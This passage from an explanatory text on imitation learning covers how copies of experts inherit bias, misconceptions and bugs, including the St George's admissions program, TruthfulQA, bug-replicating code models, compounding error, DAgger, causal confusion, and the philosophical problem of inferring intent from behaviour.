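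The program had achieved one of Franglen's aims, because two identical forms would now always get the same score. This removed the random error in the assessors' gradings but not their bias. His test of the program couldn't have exposed the bias, since it treated the panel's gradings as the correct answers. If the panel had been turning away the same 60 applicants, a fairer program without the penalties would have disagreed with the panel about those 60 and scored about three percentage points lower on the test.

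Whether the penalties were an error depends on the standard. An assessor who didn't want non-white students was doing what he intended, so a copy that followed his intentions would discriminate too. There is some evidence that the screening went wrong by the standard of choosing good students. Younge reports that 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants came in through clearing, the late round in which universities fill places still empty after the exam results, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants. Many of that 37% had presumably failed to get an offer earlier and then earned the grades anyway.

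Clearing also helped to hide the problem. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, so St George's looked better than most of its rivals if judged crudely by the share of such students enrolled.

### Whether the program only reflected existing bias

The editorial stresses that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". This is fair to Franglen, who hadn't invented the penalties, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. IEEE Spectrum describes the 1979 result as agreement on 90–95% of applicants, which isn't the same as a correlation. Even on that reading, the program and the panel disagreed about 5–10% of applicants, while the discrimination affected about 3%. The program could therefore have been noticeably more or less prejudiced than the panel and still have reached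 that level of agreement.

Replacing many judges with one rule changes who is penalised, even if the average penalty stays the same. Suppose ten assessors each read a tenth of the applications. Three mark down every applicant with a non-European name by 50 points, and the other seven apply no penalty. The average penalty is 15 points, so a program fitted to their gradings takes 15 points from everyone with such a name.

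| Applicant with a non-European name | Chance of an interview with the ten assessors | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Would clear the threshold by 30 points | 70% | 100% |
| Would clear the threshold by 10 points | 70% | 0% |

The program treats strong applicants better than the assessors do, but borderline applicants much worse, because they no longer have any chance of reaching an unprejudiced assessor. Whether it turns away more people overall depends on how many are close to the threshold. A copy that picks the most likely decision instead of averaging scores can also make a bias apply to every case, as happened with the refund requests that all ended up in the wrong tray.

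Assessors retire, argue with each other and adopt new attitudes, but the program would have kept applying the attitudes of the 1970s until someone edited it. Someone apparently had edited it, since Franglen replied "It used to be worse" when Collier told him that the program was illegal. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who worked on an early banking system in the 1950s, argued more broadly that computers let large institutions reinforce their existing structures when they might otherwise have had to change them, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

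But the program also made the discrimination far easier to prove. Collier needed only a few minutes and two changes to one form. Nobody could have done this with a human panel, whose members would remember the applicant and could give other reasons for their decision. To detect the same kind of bias in human selection, researchers had to compare thousands of people. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (McManus, Richards and colleagues, 1995) covered 6,901 people who had applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. The Independent reported that in 12 of the 28 schools, applicants with non-European surnames were significantly less likely to get a place. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was common in British universities, and that St George's was caught only because it had put its bias into a program.

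The program ran for four years before anyone outside the school learned what was in it. Evans had raised the problem internally in 1984, and his manager told him to keep it confidential. By Collier's account, a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and found nothing wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum, an internal review did notice the rules about names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured the committee that they came from past admissions data and would have only a marginal effect. Younge writes that the school claimed not to have known about the racial element. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but in all of them anyone at the school who looked for the information could have found it. The commission criticised the many staff who did not know what the program contained, and recommended that everyone involved in selection find out.

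The defence is partly right about where the bias came from, but that doesn't settle whether using the program was acceptable. The assessors' prejudices had been spread among several people and were hard to prove. The school turned them into a fixed rule that it could have tested in an afternoon, and relied on that rule for every applicant.

### Deleting the offending input

The form at St George's didn't record race, but the program inferred it from other entries, so leaving race out of the data isn't enough to fix the error. A *proxy* is an input that can stand in for another in this way.

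When a designer removes an input that the expert was using, training finds the proxies without anyone intending it to. Let g be 1 for applicants in a group that the assessors mark down by 15 points and 0 for everyone else, and let x be everything else on the form. If the assessors' grade is f(x) − 15g, the best prediction of it without g, in terms of squared error, is

f(x) − 15 · P(g = 1 | x).

Each applicant now loses 15 points multiplied by the probability, given the rest of the form, that they belong to the group. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, half of them in the group, and birthplace is the only clue to membership. Of the 500 in the group, 450 were born abroad, as were 50 of the other 500. The copy takes 13.5 points from everyone born abroad and 1.5 from everyone born in Britain. On average, people in the group lose 12.3 points and everyone else loses 2.7, so 9.6 points of the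 original 15-point gap remain. The copy also wrongly takes 13.5 points from the 50 people born abroad who aren't in the group, a mistake the assessors didn't make.

Deleting birthplace as well would help only if nothing else on the form gave the same information. Surnames, schools, languages and home addresses often do. Several weak clues can together identify the group almost perfectly, and then nearly the whole penalty returns. An experimental recruiting system at Amazon, which the company abandoned, marked down graduates of all-women colleges and CVs that included the word "women". Removing every such clue would eventually remove information that the school or employer needs.

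Sometimes the expert was reacting to the supposed proxy itself. The Independent reported that, in the research on the 1990 applicants, a European surname predicted getting a place better than the applicant's recorded ethnic origin did. The selectors could see the name on the form and may have been responding to it. Deleting ethnic origin from such a record would remove very little of their bias.

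Keeping the sensitive input during training can work better. In the example with 1,000 applicants, a learner given g will assign the 15-point penalty to g and none of it to birthplace. The designer can then remove the penalty by running the copy with g set to 0 for everybody. This works only if g records what the assessors responded to and the school collects that information, which the school also needs to check for bias at all. The commission recommended adding a question on racial origin to the national application form, and Lowry and Macpherson thought it ironic that protecting minorities should require identifying them.

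### Misconceptions in language models

A language model learns from the writing of a very large number of people, many of whom are wrong about the same things. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term *imitative falsehood* for a false answer that has a high likelihood in the text the model learned from. The paper contrasts these falsehoods with errors that come from a failure to learn. For example, when asked for 1,241 × 123, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, answered 14,812 instead of 152,643 because it hadn't learned to multiply. A larger model that predicts text better should make fewer errors like this, but by the loss argument it should also repeat more of the false things that people often write.

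"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tests language models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, counting "no comment" as truthful, while a person who could use the internet scored 94%. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only, "You smash a mirror," while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

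The models gave these answers at a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks its most likely choice. This setting let the chess networks play better than the players they learned from, but it doesn't correct a misconception that many people share, because the misconception is then the most likely answer.

The team tested its first batch of questions on GPT-3 and discarded those the model consistently got right. The 437 that remained became part of the 817, so the 58% doesn't measure how often GPT-3 was wrong in ordinary use. Choosing questions this way also meant that they might have triggered some quirk of GPT-3 unrelated to human beliefs. The team tested this in three ways. It changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia of the same form, and the larger models did better on these than the smaller ones. It reworded the questions, and the scores hardly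 changed. It also tested the GPT-Neo/J models, which hadn't been used to choose the questions, and their scores also fell as the models got larger. These tests make a quirk of wording unlikely, though Lin and colleagues admit that they are less able to rule out subtler weaknesses to do with meaning.

Scores on the benchmark no longer decline with model size. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, an update from the benchmark's creators, reports that by early 2025 the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often had the highest scores. The update was a response to *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), which showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. An audit called *judging by the cover* found that even in the revised version, superficial features such as an answer's length and number of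 negations help to distinguish true answers from false ones, so the scores call for some caution.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) examines the change across many model sizes. For each step up in size within a family, it divides the change in the TruthfulQA score by the change in a reasoning score. In 14 families trained in the standard way, this ratio is negative among small models and positive among large ones, and the size at which it turns positive differs by family. In two other families, Phi and Gemma, whose makers selected the training data more carefully, truthfulness rose with reasoning at every size tested. That would fit the idea that better records contain fewer errors to copy, but two families are not many, and they differ from the others in more than their data.

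The turning point need not contradict the loss argument that better prediction should bring more imitation. A medical textbook and a page of old wives' tales give different answers to the same question, and a model lowers its loss by learning which kind of text gives which answer. A small model may learn only the most common answer, while a larger one can learn both and reply according to which kind of text the question resembles.

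An experiment with psychological myths gives some support to this explanation. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, presented four models with 50 false statements, such as "We only use 10% of our brains", and asked whether each was true. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model accepted 8% of them, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o 24%. The human acceptance rates used for comparison, from an earlier study, were 51% and 63%. Koopman and Zuccon then had the models write passages defending the myths and gave them these passages as background. Acceptance rose to 65% for Llama 3.3, 51% for Gemini and 41% for GPT-4o, but fell to 4% for Llama 4. When the passages argued against the myths, only GPT-4o still accepted any. Most of the models had evidently learned both the myths and their corrections, and the prompt determined which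 they gave.

All 50 statements were false, so a model that tended to answer "false" would have done well without knowing any psychology. The low rates are also weak evidence about copying, because these models are no longer pure copies of human text. Their developers trained them further with other objectives, including some meant to improve their answers. Lin and colleagues had recommended such training in 2021, arguing that more imitation wouldn't solve the problem. Koopman and Zuccon suggest that a model whose developers took less care over its data and responses might resemble people more closely, and they propose testing this by training an open model on texts that support or refute the myths.

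### Bugs that code models repeat

Public code contains both bugs and their later corrections, and a model that learns to predict code learns from both. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) studied bugs confined to a single statement. They found that Codex, the OpenAI model behind the programming assistant Copilot at the time, helped programmers avoid some of these bugs. But it was up to twice as likely to write a known bug word for word as to write the known correction. Earlier studies they cite found that Codex also reproduced security vulnerabilities from its training data.

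In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on seven models released before 2025. They took 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects, and asked the models to continue the code from just before each faulty line. One of the lines should have fetched data from an object called p2, but the programmer had written p1, probably after copying the line above, and GPT-3.5 also wrote p1.

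GPT-4o produced the corrected line exactly in 151 cases and the original bug exactly in 152. Of its completions that were closer to the bug than to the correction, 83% matched the bug exactly. For Gemma, a smaller model from Google, the share was 15%. Guo and colleagues give an average of 44%, but the counts in their results come to 415 of 1,043, or about 40%.

The same models did better on ordinary lines from the same projects. GPT-4 wrote the correct line exactly in 30% of ordinary cases and 12% of bug-prone ones. In another 11% of the bug-prone cases, it wrote the historical bug exactly. It therefore matched something a programmer had written in 23% of the bug-prone cases, not far below the 30% for ordinary ones, so much of its apparent loss of skill came from successfully predicting the buggy line.

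An exact match may occur because the model memorised that particular file, which is plausible for GPT-4o, since the Defects4J projects are public. Or the buggy line may be what most programmers would write at that point, so a good predictor would write it without having seen the file. Guo and colleagues lean towards memorisation. Deleting the buggy files from the training data would deal with memorisation, but would not stop a model from predicting a common mistake. Exact matches in this study don't measure how often code models write bugs in general, because the researchers deliberately chose places where people had gone wrong.

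Guo and colleagues also tried to repair the output by having the model write several completions and then selecting one. They tested a voting rule that selected the completion most similar to the others, selection by the model itself, and selection by a separate model trained on bugs and their corrections. These methods made the results more consistent but didn't significantly reduce the error rate. The voting result is unsurprising, because voting removes only random errors and these bugs came back each time. Models that reason at length before answering did well, but Guo and colleagues thought them too slow for completing code as a programmer types.

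### Copied errors and invented ones

A wrong answer from a copy doesn't show where the error came from. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) sorts faulty programs by what is wrong with them, and some of its categories are hard to trace to human programmers. It attributes 21% of the faulty samples to misreading the request. Others contain syntax errors, which stop a program from running, or "silly mistakes", such as a test whose two outcomes lead to the same instruction. People make these mistakes too, but they usually correct them before publishing the code, so the training data should contain few of them.

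Two checks help separate copied errors from invented ones. The first is whether the error is common in the human record, and the second is how it changes as the model gets better at predicting that record.

| Error | Common in the record? | Expected effect of better prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck | Yes | More frequent, unless the model also learns which texts to follow |
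| 1,241 × 123 = 14,812 | No | Less frequent |
| Writing p1 where the program needs p2 | Yes, in that project's history | More frequent |
| Giving both outcomes of a test the same instruction | Rarely | Less frequent |

Research on false statements by language models makes a similar distinction. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) separates widespread human misconceptions that a model repeats from details that it fabricates, such as a wrong date or author. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) traces imitative falsehoods to incorrect or biased training data. It also lists another cause, statements that were true when written but have since become false. These fit neither category, because the writer made no error and the model copied the statement accurately.

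## Errors the copy adds, and what it learns from recorded mistakes

A copy can fail even when the expert it learned from never made a mistake. Suppose a driver keeps to the middle of her lane throughout a recorded journey. The copy steers almost exactly as she did, but drifts slightly to the left. Its camera now shows a view of the road that isn't in the recording, so it has no example of how to steer from there. If it steers badly, it moves further left, where the view is even less like the recording. Its errors build up in this way until the car leaves the road.

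This is *compounding error*, and it affects tasks in which each action changes the situations that follow, such as driving, flying and writing a long program. It didn't affect Goldberg's models of clinicians, because a wrong rating for one patient doesn't alter the next patient's test scores. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces reports of the problem back to Pomerleau's work of 1988, at the start of imitation learning.

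### How small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of decisions in the task, and let ε be the probability that the copy departs from the expert's action, averaged over the situations that the expert visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the expected total cost J satisfies

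J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The square of T comes from multiplying two worst cases. Over T decisions, the chance that the copy departs from the expert at least once is at most T × ε. After that, it may be in a situation the expert never faced, where its training doesn't guarantee how it will behave, so it could incur the maximum loss at each of up to T remaining steps.

Suppose a copy agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time, so ε is 0.001. The table gives the expected number of bad steps in two cases, one where the decisions don't affect each other and one where the copy never recovers from its first error. It also gives the number according to the bound.

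| Decisions in the task | Unconnected decisions | No recovery after the first error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

Doubling the length doubles the damage in the first case and almost quadruples it in the second. A test that checks the copy only on recorded situations would show 99.9% agreement in both cases.

In many tasks, such errors do less harm. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using the previous letter as a clue to the next. When the previous letter was always correct in training, the program read 83.6% of characters correctly. Training it on its own guesses raised the figure to only 85.5%. One misread letter does little harm here because the program still has an image of the next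 one.

### Asking the expert about the copy's situations

The method that produced the 85.5% is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It begins with ordinary behavioural cloning. The copy then attempts the task, and the expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached. The copy trains again on all the data collected so far, including her answers, and the cycle repeats. The copy's mistakes determine which situations enter the data, but the expert supplies every action the copy learns to predict.

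Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, with a person demonstrating the steering. A copy trained by ordinary cloning kept falling off, and recording more laps didn't help, because the laps were very similar and none showed how to get back from the edge. A copy trained with 15 rounds of DAgger never fell off.

In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that jumped over obstacles well before reaching them. The cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle because the planner had never been in that position. Copies trained with DAgger met this situation in later rounds and learned to escape.

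DAgger has a better guarantee when errors are repairable. Let u be the largest number of bad steps that a single wrong action can lead to if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The copy then takes at most about uTε more bad steps than the expert, plus a constant, with ε now measured in the situations the copy itself reaches. If the expert can repair any error with at most five bad steps, then for a task of 100 decisions with an ε of 0.001, uTε is 0.5, compared with 10 under the earlier guarantee. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

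DAgger also requires the expert to be available, and it may be unsafe to put a human driver in the situations that a half-trained copy gets into. DAgger removes errors that the copy added but leaves the expert's systematic errors in place. If the accounts clerk distrusts new suppliers, she will still distrust them when she says what to do in the situations the copy reaches.

### Where the square applies

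The bound treats ε as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead asked how often a copy trained on n recorded runs departs from the expert at any point in a run. They showed that if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, this probability falls in proportion to 1/n, however long the runs are. Longer runs give the copy more chances to go wrong, but they also give it more evidence to learn from.

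If the score for the whole task is capped, as when a maths answer is either right or wrong, the copy's expected loss doesn't depend on the task's length. If every step adds to the score, the loss grows in proportion to the length rather than to its square. Foster and colleagues found that the loss didn't grow with length in a simulated walking task or in the Atari game BeamRider. They also proved that asking the expert for more answers, as DAgger does, can't improve on these results without further assumptions.

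The result requires the copy to minimise the logarithmic loss (the usual prediction loss), apply the same rule throughout the task, and be able to represent the expert's policy exactly. If the expert acts with some randomness and every step counts towards the score, the error can again grow with the square of the task's length.

Real copies often fail the condition that they can represent the expert. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested tasks in which the learner sees only part of the situation. Behavioural cloning's error grew strongly with task length, and DAgger's grew less. Together with the results of Foster and colleagues, this suggests that errors compound more because the copy can't match the expert than because there are too few recordings.

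Errors can grow faster when the copy is a robot, because its actions are continuous quantities such as forces and angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert, the copy and the system they control are all simple. With a fixed set of separate actions, such as the clerk's buttons or a language model's words, error grows at most polynomially (no faster than a power of the length). If the system is unstable, so that small disturbances grow by themselves, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid the exponential growth.

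One common remedy is to have the robot choose several actions at once and carry them all out before looking again. If a task of 100 steps is split into blocks of ten, the robot makes only ten decisions. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that engineers often justify long blocks by arguing that errors compound less when there are fewer decisions. However, the robot can't respond to anything that happens during a block.

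### Causal confusion

A copy can also predict the expert's actions for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera can see the dashboard, the copy may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded actions very well, because the light is almost always on when the driver is braking. It is useless on the road, because the light comes on only after the copy has braked. A copy that can't see the dashboard drives better, because it has to learn to brake for what is in front of the car, such as a pedestrian.

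The driver in this example never used the light, so the error isn't hers. Testing the copy on more recordings won't reveal the error either, because the light and the braking occur together in those too. The light stops being a reliable sign of when to brake only once the copy is driving.

Previous actions can mislead a copy in the same way. Suppose a log records ten moments a second and the driver brakes for three seconds once a minute. Her action changes only twice in the 600 moments of that minute, so the rule "do whatever you did last" is right 99.7% of the time, but a car that follows it will never start to brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and finds it widespread among copies that are given a history of recent events.

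De Haan and colleagues produced the effect deliberately by adding the previous action to the inputs for several simple control tasks and video games. Copies with this input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as copies without it or never did. In Pong, the extra input made the copy better at predicting unseen recordings but worse at playing.

They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. A copy that saw the car's recent path predicted held-out recordings better than one that didn't. But when driving, it covered only about half the distance, needed more than twice as many interventions, and had almost twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

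Hiding the misleading input solves the problem if someone knows which input it is. For cases where nobody knows, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of the inputs. They then find the best subset by letting the copy act with different subsets and comparing its scores, or by asking the expert about situations in which the subsets lead to different actions. In their tests, this needed far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger did.

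Other researchers collect more evidence about what the expert was paying attention to. *GABRIL* (2025) uses a record of where the expert was looking. This might help with a problem described in *CIVIL* (2025), in which a robot is trained to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl and may learn to locate the cup by finding the bowl.

### Information missing from the record

Sometimes the reason for an action isn't in the log. Suppose the clerk's colleagues warn her by telephone about 40 fraudulent invoices in every 1,000. She holds those 40 and pays the rest, and is right every time. If nothing on the invoices distinguishes the fraudulent ones, the log shows her holding 4% of invoices for no apparent reason.

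A copy that samples from her policy will also hold about 40 invoices, but on average fewer than two of them will be fraudulent. A copy that always takes the most likely action will pay all 1,000. Because the data leaves out the telephone warnings, her skill looks exactly like random error, and a method that removes random error will also remove her skill. Recording the warnings would help, but collecting more of the same data won't.

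Experts often have information that the copy lacks. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that a person demonstrating a task has more senses than the robot learning from them. In the Mario experiment, the planner could read the game's internal state and simulate the exact result of each jump, while the copy had only features of the recent images.

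Recordings can also pair an action with the wrong situation. In the flight-simulator experiments, a pilot took at least a second to respond to a sudden event, so the view when she moved the stick wasn't the one that had prompted her. Pilots also anticipate, and may prepare a movement before the plane reaches the point where it is needed. Sammut writes that there was no way to know what the pilot had been responding to. His team chose a fixed delay, matched each movement with the state of the plane that much earlier, and built a corresponding delay into the autopilot.

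If the learner assumes the wrong delay, the error can go unnoticed in familiar conditions. Suppose a pilot climbing at 20 feet per second anticipates perfectly and moves the stick at 2,000 feet. With an assumed delay of one second, the learner pairs her movement with 1,980 feet. The autopilot detects 1,980 feet, waits a second and moves the stick at 2,000 feet, just as she did. If the plane climbs at 40 feet per second, the pilot will still act at 2,000 feet, but the autopilot won't act until 2,020.

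The simulator also added some spurious actions. When a pilot pushed the stick to one side and let it return, the simulator recorded every position in between as though she had chosen it. The team was able to filter these out before training only because it understood how the recording worked.

### Why flawless demonstrations can make a worse copy

A copy can learn very little from a perfect demonstration of level flight. Once the plane is at the right height and heading in calm air, the pilot doesn't need to do anything, so the recording has few examples of what to do when the plane is too low or pointing the wrong way.

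This helps explain why the early flight and crane clones coped badly with unfamiliar conditions. Sammut reports that Arentz addressed the problem in 1994 by adding random disturbances, such as turbulence, to the flight simulator. The pilots had to keep correcting for these, and clones trained on their flights coped better with changing conditions. Sammut gives no figures for the improvement.

The turbulence produced examples of recovery without requiring the pilots to fly badly. The original logs contained some recoveries from lapses of attention, but pruning seems to have removed many of them. The clean-up effect may therefore have made the autopilots smoother in calm conditions but less able to deal with trouble.

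Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, say that noise makes a clone more robust only to some extent, because rules linking situations to actions do not represent how an action serves a goal. The clone has nothing to work from in a completely new situation. Suc and Bratko (2000), in *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, separately learned the path along which the operator steered the system and how the system responded to the controls. A controller can use what was learned about the system's responses to return to the operator's path, and they report that this usually worked better than copying actions directly.

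A later method, DART (Laskey and colleagues, 2017), adds the disturbance to the expert's controls. If the expert steers straight ahead, the system may turn the wheel slightly to the left, and she has to correct it. The log records the actions she chose, without the random changes, for the copy to learn from. The designers set the amount of noise to resemble the errors they expect from the copy, so that she encounters the situations the copy is likely to get into. She stays in control throughout, so a half-trained copy never has to drive, as it does in DAgger.

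For robots, changing the data may be essential, because a proof shows that a better learning procedure alone can't prevent error from growing exponentially. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* therefore studies two changes outside the learning procedure: carrying out actions in blocks and having the expert explore more widely during recording.

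### Mistakes followed by corrections

Language models can also benefit from records that include mistakes. In *Stream of Search* (2024), Gandhi and colleagues trained two models to play Countdown, a game in which a player combines several numbers to reach a target. The first model learned only from correct solutions, and the second from written-out searches that included dead ends and returns to earlier steps. The second model solved considerably more problems, even though its training examples were much less efficient and some never reached the target.

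This comparison changes more than the number of mistakes, because a written search also shows how to find a solution. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2* (2024), Ye and colleagues isolate the effect of mistakes more closely. They generated school-style maths problems with step-by-step solutions, then inserted wrong steps, each followed by a marker retracting it and then by the correct step. Models trained on these solutions were more accurate than models trained on the same amount of error-free data.

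The models rarely repeated the wrong steps when they chose their most likely output, as expected if the errors were scattered. A model can therefore learn to take back errors while rarely making them.

Recorded mistakes do much more harm when nobody corrects them. Sriraman and colleagues studied the case where noise sometimes replaces an expert's actions. If each action has a 5% chance of being replaced, only about one in 169 runs of 100 steps contains no noise. In the worst case, nothing recorded after a slip shows what the expert would have done without it. The number of recordings needed can then grow exponentially with the length of the run, by a factor of about 169 for 100 steps and 28,500 for 200.

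Asking the noisy expert about the situations the copy reaches avoids this. The expert's earlier mistakes no longer determine which situation the next question is about, so each answer still has a 95% chance of being free of noise. The number of questions needed then grows at most polynomially with the length of the task.

The team tested the idea on a model that had to add 31 numbers step by step and give the remainder after division by seven. The expert had a 20% chance of error at each step, and everything it wrote after its first error was random. A copy trained by behavioural cloning learned nothing from this expert. A copy that wrote out its own most likely steps, and trained on the expert's noisy answers about them, reached perfect accuracy. Existing methods that sampled the copy's steps also failed, so asking the expert about the copy's own steps wasn't enough by itself.

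Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied DAgger to models that fix faults in software. A larger teacher model and a smaller student shared the work on each problem, with each turn assigned at random and more turns going to the student as training went on. At every turn, the teacher generated the action it would take next. The student's mistakes stayed in the history it read, but the student was trained only to predict the teacher's actions.

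The comparison copy learned only from the teacher's own runs that passed the software's tests. The table gives the share of 466 problems that each copy solved.

| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Successful teacher runs only | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Teacher's answers on mixed runs | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The smaller student solved about 20 more problems when trained on mixed runs than when trained on successful runs alone, and the larger student solved about 30 more. As training on successful runs continued, the smaller student's choices in situations it had reached itself first moved closer to the teacher's and then drifted away, as expected from compounding error. Training on mixed runs largely prevented this drift.

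Suppose the clerk pays an invoice she meant to hold, notices, and rings the bank to stop the payment. A copy can learn different things from this mistake, depending on how the episode is used in its training.

| Treatment of the episode | What the copy can learn |
|---|---|
| Delete all of it | Nothing about the slip or its repair |
| Keep the mistaken payment as an action to predict, but delete the call | To make the slip as often as she does, if it samples, and leave it uncorrected |
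| Keep both as actions to predict | To make the slip as often as she does, if it samples, and then repair it |
| Show the mistaken payment as part of the situation, and keep only the call as an action to predict | To repair a mistaken payment, whoever made it |

The last treatment is the most useful for a firm that wants its invoices handled well, but someone has to know that the payment was the mistake and the call was the repair. An ordinary log of a clerk's work doesn't label mistakes and repairs. The experiments avoided this difficulty because Ye and colleagues inserted the wrong steps themselves, Li and colleagues used only the teacher's actions as training targets, and Arentz's disturbances came from the simulator.

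## Why behaviour alone does not show what the expert meant to do

Before paying a refund, a shop's clerk may check the receipt against the till records. He does this for 95% of refunds from Monday to Thursday, but for only 20% on Fridays, when the queue is usually long. The shop wants a program that follows his intended procedure, and his log fits at least three accounts of what that is. He may follow a rule with a Friday exception, perhaps because a colleague goes through all of Friday's refunds the next morning. He may mean to make the check every day but forget when he is rushed. Or he may skip it on purpose when Friday's queue is long, so that people wait less.

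| Account | What the clerk does on a quiet Friday | What the copy should do on a busy Friday |
|---|---|---|
| A rule with a Friday exception | Skips the check | Skip the check |
| A slip caused by haste | Makes the check | Make the check |
| A wish for shorter queues | Makes the check | Skip the check |

Watching him on a quiet Friday would test the first account, but it wouldn't separate the other two. Whether he forgets the check or skips it on purpose, he leaves it out when the queue is long and makes it when the queue is short. Yet the copy should leave out the check only if he does so on purpose. The shop could ask him, but his answer is just more behaviour, and a clerk who skips checks on purpose might say he forgot.

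### Kripke's argument about error

The philosopher Saul Kripke found a general form of this problem in Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument of Kripke's 1982 book, which asks what makes it true that a person means addition by "plus". Suppose she has never added a number as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that she has been following a different rule, "quaddition", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both rules. If she meant quaddition, she must answer 5 to 68 + 57, not 125, to be consistent with her past use.

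Kripke calls the suggestion "absolutely wild", but it is hard to say which fact about her makes it false. Her past answers don't rule it out. The obvious next candidate is her dispositions, meaning the answers she would give if asked. On this view, she means addition because she would say 125.

However, people also have dispositions to make mistakes. The encyclopedia gives the example of Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means, he means addition without carrying, and 28 is the right answer. On this theory nobody could make a systematic mistake, because any regular departure from a rule would become part of the rule. Similarly, a copy that takes the refund clerk's procedure directly from his behaviour would make his Friday lapses an exception in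 the procedure.

One reply, from the philosopher Jared Warren, is to count only how a person stably responds in normal situations, when he isn't drunk, exhausted or otherwise impaired. This might exclude the clerk's busy Fridays, although someone would have to decide that a situation he faces every week isn't normal. It doesn't obviously help with Smith, who may forget to carry even when he is wide awake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that normal situations would have to be ones in which the person answers correctly, and it is hard to see how to describe them without already knowing what he means.

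David Lewis answered that some rules are more natural than others. Someone who adds does the same thing when the numbers get large, while quaddition needs an extra "or" clause. "Always check the receipt" has the same advantage over "check the receipt except on Fridays". But shops do have rules with exceptions, and Smith's case is a bigger problem for this approach. Addition without carrying has fewer steps than addition, so if simpler rules are more natural, Lewis's approach favours the wrong account of what Smith means.

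Other philosophers deny that facts about meaning reduce to facts about behaviour or dispositions. Crispin Wright holds that a person's best judgement about what she intends determines what she intends. In the answer Kripke offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, we give up the search for such facts but keep the ordinary practice of talking about meaning. Even if the sceptic is wrong, the problem remains for someone building a copy. There may well be a fact about whether the clerk meant to check receipts on Fridays, but his log doesn't contain it.

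### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a related result about inverse reinforcement learning in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, π. For the refund clerk, this would include what he does on quiet Fridays, what he does with a new scanner, and how he would answer any question. More observation can't help, because the observer can already predict everything he will do.

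They then divide the person into two parts. One is the reward function R, with scores between −1 and 1. The other is the *planner* p, which is whatever turns the person's wants into behaviour, so it includes the person's skill along with every bias and lapse. A pair (p, R) fits the person if

p(R) = π.

An error is then an action that serves R less well than another action would have. Someone who knew the right R could therefore find the clerk's errors, but choosing the wrong R would lead them to label the wrong actions as errors.

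Every reward function is compatible with every policy π, because we can choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Acting cautiously does not guarantee a small loss either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues which shows that, whatever a system does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss. The observer can't rule out that reward function, since they all fit the behaviour.

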